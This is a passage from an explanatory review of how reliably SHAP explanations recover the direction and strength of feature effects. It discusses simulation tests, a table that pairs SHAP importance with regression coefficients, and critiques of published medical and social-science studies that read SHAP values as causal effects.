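The revised paper scores changes in SHAP values instead of their raw signs. Its direction test changes one feature of a case by one, two or three standard deviations, up or down, and recomputes the SHAP value. The score is the share of these changes for which the SHAP value and the true outcome move in the same direction, with an allowance for very small effects. A linear model whose coefficients all have the right signs now scores 100% instead of 50%.

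To assess strength, the researchers rank the features by average SHAP magnitude in both the fitted model and the true formula, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This is a fair way to detect a badly fitted model, but because the "true" importance is itself a SHAP importance, it can't show whether average SHAP magnitude is a good measure of importance.

Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlation, and the number of squared terms and interactions. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of model and explained the most accurate one. On average, SHAP did well for both direction and strength, and better than LIME. But scores were much lower on some datasets, and SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. They stress these failures because analysts with real data usually can't tell whether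 their dataset is one of the bad ones.

A low direction score does not always mean that the model is wrong. For example, a model could perfectly learn f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ from section five, where the features are independent and standard normal. Raising x₁ by one unit changes its SHAP value by 1 + x₂ and the outcome by 1 + 2x₂. These changes have opposite signs when x₂ is between −1 and −0.5, which is 15% of cases. Because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to x₂, even this perfect model scores only about 85% for x₁. Applying the direction test to the true formula as well would separate this effect from errors in the fitted model.

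Among the properties of the data, the researchers identify correlation as the main cause of the errors. In each simulated dataset, only one pair of features can be correlated, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the two columns are identical, although the formula that generates the outcomes gives them separate coefficients. If those are +0.8 and −0.5, any method can estimate only their sum, +0.3, from the data and cannot detect that one of them is negative. Part of the correlation result therefore comes from datasets where recovering the separate coefficients is impossible. The experiment includes no correlations of 0.8 or 0.9, where recovering them is difficult but possible.

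In other respects, the test is easier than real research. The outcomes depend only on recorded features, so confounding can't reverse a sign, and the scores cover only the five features with the largest explanation values. The test also changes one feature of one case, whereas readers of a summary plot compare different people. But the outcomes are all yes or no, which makes the test harder because they reveal less about the underlying formula than a price or a blood pressure would. The error rates might be higher or lower for regression models on real data.

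The paper's demonstration contains a ranking error that the researchers don't discuss. They simulated people deciding whether to download an app and standardised the features so that the coefficients would be comparable. Privacy concern had a coefficient of −2.0 in the simulation and peer influence had 0.8, but peer influence had the largest average SHAP magnitude in the fitted model, which was 72% accurate.

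### Accuracy and agreement as warning signs

More accurate models tended to have better explanations. When Wang and colleagues trained models of varying quality on the same datasets, SHAP's direction score rose by about 0.10 for each 5-percentage-point increase in accuracy. However, in one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th across ten models with accuracies within 3 points of one another.

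The researchers suggest using such disagreement as a warning. They measured how closely the ten best models for each dataset agreed on the ranking of features, and compared this with how well the explanations matched the truth. The correlation was 0.79 for strength but only 0.33 for direction, so agreement on rankings accounts for about 63% of the variation in the strength scores and 11% in the direction scores. If several good models rank the features alike, an analyst has some reason to trust the ranking but little evidence that the signs are right.

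Averaging the explanations over the ten models is another possible remedy, but the paper's main text reports that this improved SHAP's direction scores, while its appendix reports that it significantly lowered them. Using 2,000 background cases instead of 500 made no significant difference, which suggests that sampling error was not the main problem.

### Reporting a coefficient for direction

The φ-table of Kim and colleagues, introduced in section three, addresses the misreading of signs by listing each feature's SHAP importance next to its coefficient from a linear regression fitted to the model's predictions. The table also reports the regression's fidelity (the share of the variation in the predictions that it reproduces), a confidence interval for each coefficient, and how stable the coefficients are when the analyst resamples the cases.

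Kim and colleagues first tried the table on simulated data in which some features had a clear direction and others, such as one with a symmetric curve, did not. Across 100 repetitions, the coefficients of the features with a clear direction always had the right sign. Of the features that SHAP ranked highest, 56% had no clear direction. The table wrongly gave a strong direction to about 7% of the features designed to have none.

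They then took the features of seven real datasets, generated outcomes from a known formula, and trained a random forest on each. The table below shows four of these datasets. Its confidence intervals should contain the true coefficient 95% of the time.

| Dataset | Correct signs | Intervals containing the right coefficient | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 100% | 99% | 0.86 |
| Bike sharing | 91% | 97% | 0.72 |
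| Power plant | 97% | 99% | 0.07 |
| California housing | 75% | 75% | 0.22 |

The "right" coefficient here is the one that best approximates the random forest's predictions over the full sample, not the one in the formula that generated the outcomes. These results therefore show how well the table describes the model. The power plant row shows that an accurate coefficient can describe very little, because the regression reproduces only 7% of the variation in the forest's predictions.

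In the California data with the original house prices, average occupancy ranks second by SHAP importance, but its coefficient is −0.03 with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07, so the table correctly gives no direction. Someone who saw only the ranking, without the extra columns, might assume that crowding has a clear effect on the predicted price.

In the example on buildings' heating needs, the table labels both surface area and relative compactness as "negative", with intervals well away from zero. But all the buildings in that dataset have the same volume, so compactness necessarily falls as surface area rises. Since neither can change while the other stays fixed, neither sign means much alone. Resampling the cases can't reveal this, because every sample contains the same relationship.

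The first version of the proposal, called the φ-test, adjusted its intervals because the analyst had used the same data to choose the features. The adjustment treated the model's predictions as a straight-line function plus random noise, but a fitted model's predictions contain no such noise. They depart from a straight line because of curvature and interactions. The revised version uses standard errors that don't need this assumption and leaves the adjustment for choosing features to future work. Kim and colleagues state that the coefficients describe the fitted model and don't estimate causal effects or the process behind the real outcome.

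### Examples from published studies

In *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States*, Treister-Goltzman (2025) used regression models to predict the percentage of babies with low birth weight in 35 cities over 13 years. She acknowledges that many of the 33 candidate predictors, such as poverty and crime, could be strongly correlated. But she argues that the SHAP ranking is "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" because SHAP averages over all the orders in which features can join the model.

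Averaging over orders only determines how SHAP divides the credit within one fitted model. It can't correct the coefficients of a model that has split the credit between correlated features arbitrarily. For example, poverty, racial segregation and prenatal care were each among the most influential predictors in three of Treister-Goltzman's four best models. The remaining model used none of these, only single-parent families, chlamydia infections, violent crime and hazardous air. Yet it had the lowest typical error of the four and accounted for 81% of the variance, about the same as the others.

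She then recommends chlamydia screening, more prenatal care and measures against segregation. The SHAP values add little support for these ideas, though the ideas may be good and she cites other evidence for several of the associations. Another influential predictor was life expectancy, which partly depends on infant deaths and so may be a result of low birth weight as well as a sign of its causes.

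Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022), in *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, were much more careful about causation. They drew a causal diagram, used it to choose which variables to adjust for in each analysis, and fitted flexible tree models to 9,504 records from a walking clinic. They then "computed causal effect magnitudes as Shapley values".

Even if the diagram is right, that last step confuses a Shapley value with a causal effect. Suppose each extra degree of twist in the thigh bone causes the foot to turn inward by half a degree, and the average twist is 30 degrees. A patient with 30 degrees of twist gets a Shapley value of zero, although the causal effect of surgery that removed 20 degrees would be to turn the foot outward by 10. If the twist doesn't interact with other variables, the difference between the Shapley values at two levels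 of twist gives the effect of moving from one to the other. The researchers' plots of Shapley values against each variable can therefore be informative. Their importance scores, which average the magnitudes of the Shapley values, are harder to interpret because they also depend on how much a variable differs among the clinic's patients.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predicted calcium deposits in the heart's arteries from routine check-ups. They used SHAP plots to show "the direction and magnitude of feature effects", although their final model was a logistic regression, whose coefficients already give each feature's direction. Pulse ranked fourth of the 13 features. But in the training data, the median pulse was 79 beats per minute for people with deposits and 80 for those without, which was not a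 statistically significant difference. Pulse could still rank high because the model's weight for it applies with blood pressure, sex and the other features held fixed. A doctor who read the ranking as a list of the strongest risk factors would probably overrate pulse.

Akaydın Gültürk and Genç (2026) were more careful in *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*. They asked whether blood counts can help distinguish high-grade from low-grade tumours in 225 women, and checked whether the model predicted anything before interpreting any SHAP values. The blood-count model had an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50, and about a quarter of models trained on shuffled outcomes would do as well. SHAP would still produce a ranking and a plot for such a model. As the researchers point out, an explanation shows how a model uses its inputs, not that it does better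 than chance. The corresponding check in regression is whether the model predicts new cases better than the average outcome does.

Before fitting the main model, the researchers also removed redundant variables until collinearity was no longer severe. All the inflammation measures came from the same few cell counts, and at least one of the original 14 variables was almost completely predictable from the others. They also left out the cancer's stage and other consequences of a high grade, and compared the SHAP results with those of another importance measure.

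Another check changed how they interpreted age and two blood tests. With these three features, the AUC was 0.69 for all the women but 0.39 for those with the most common type of tumour. The model had apparently learned to identify the rarer types, nearly all of which are high-grade. A SHAP plot for all the women would have shown large values for these features, but not why they improved the predictions.

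### Using SHAP to suggest hypotheses

Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for a conclusion about the world, because reliability and faithfulness establish different things. Reliability is how well the predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. The two floor-area models can meet both standards and still give feature 2 opposite signs.

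If all the good models agreed, that conflict would disappear, but their agreement wouldn't be enough either. In section eight, every accurate model trained on dose alone gives the drug the wrong sign. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can support hypotheses when there is outside evidence, but can't justify claims about how a phenomenon works.

Wang and colleagues likewise recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses rather than confirm them, and cite studies that followed up with other methods. In 2023, Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. In 2022, Senoner and colleagues used SHAP to identify production settings that might affect quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then tested their hypotheses in a real application.

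If an analyst picks the five features that look strongest out of 50, some of them will look strong partly by chance, and an ordinary significance test on the same data will tend to confirm them. Running the test on data set aside before computing any SHAP values avoids this, but it doesn't help with a missing confounder, which would affect both parts of the data in the same way.
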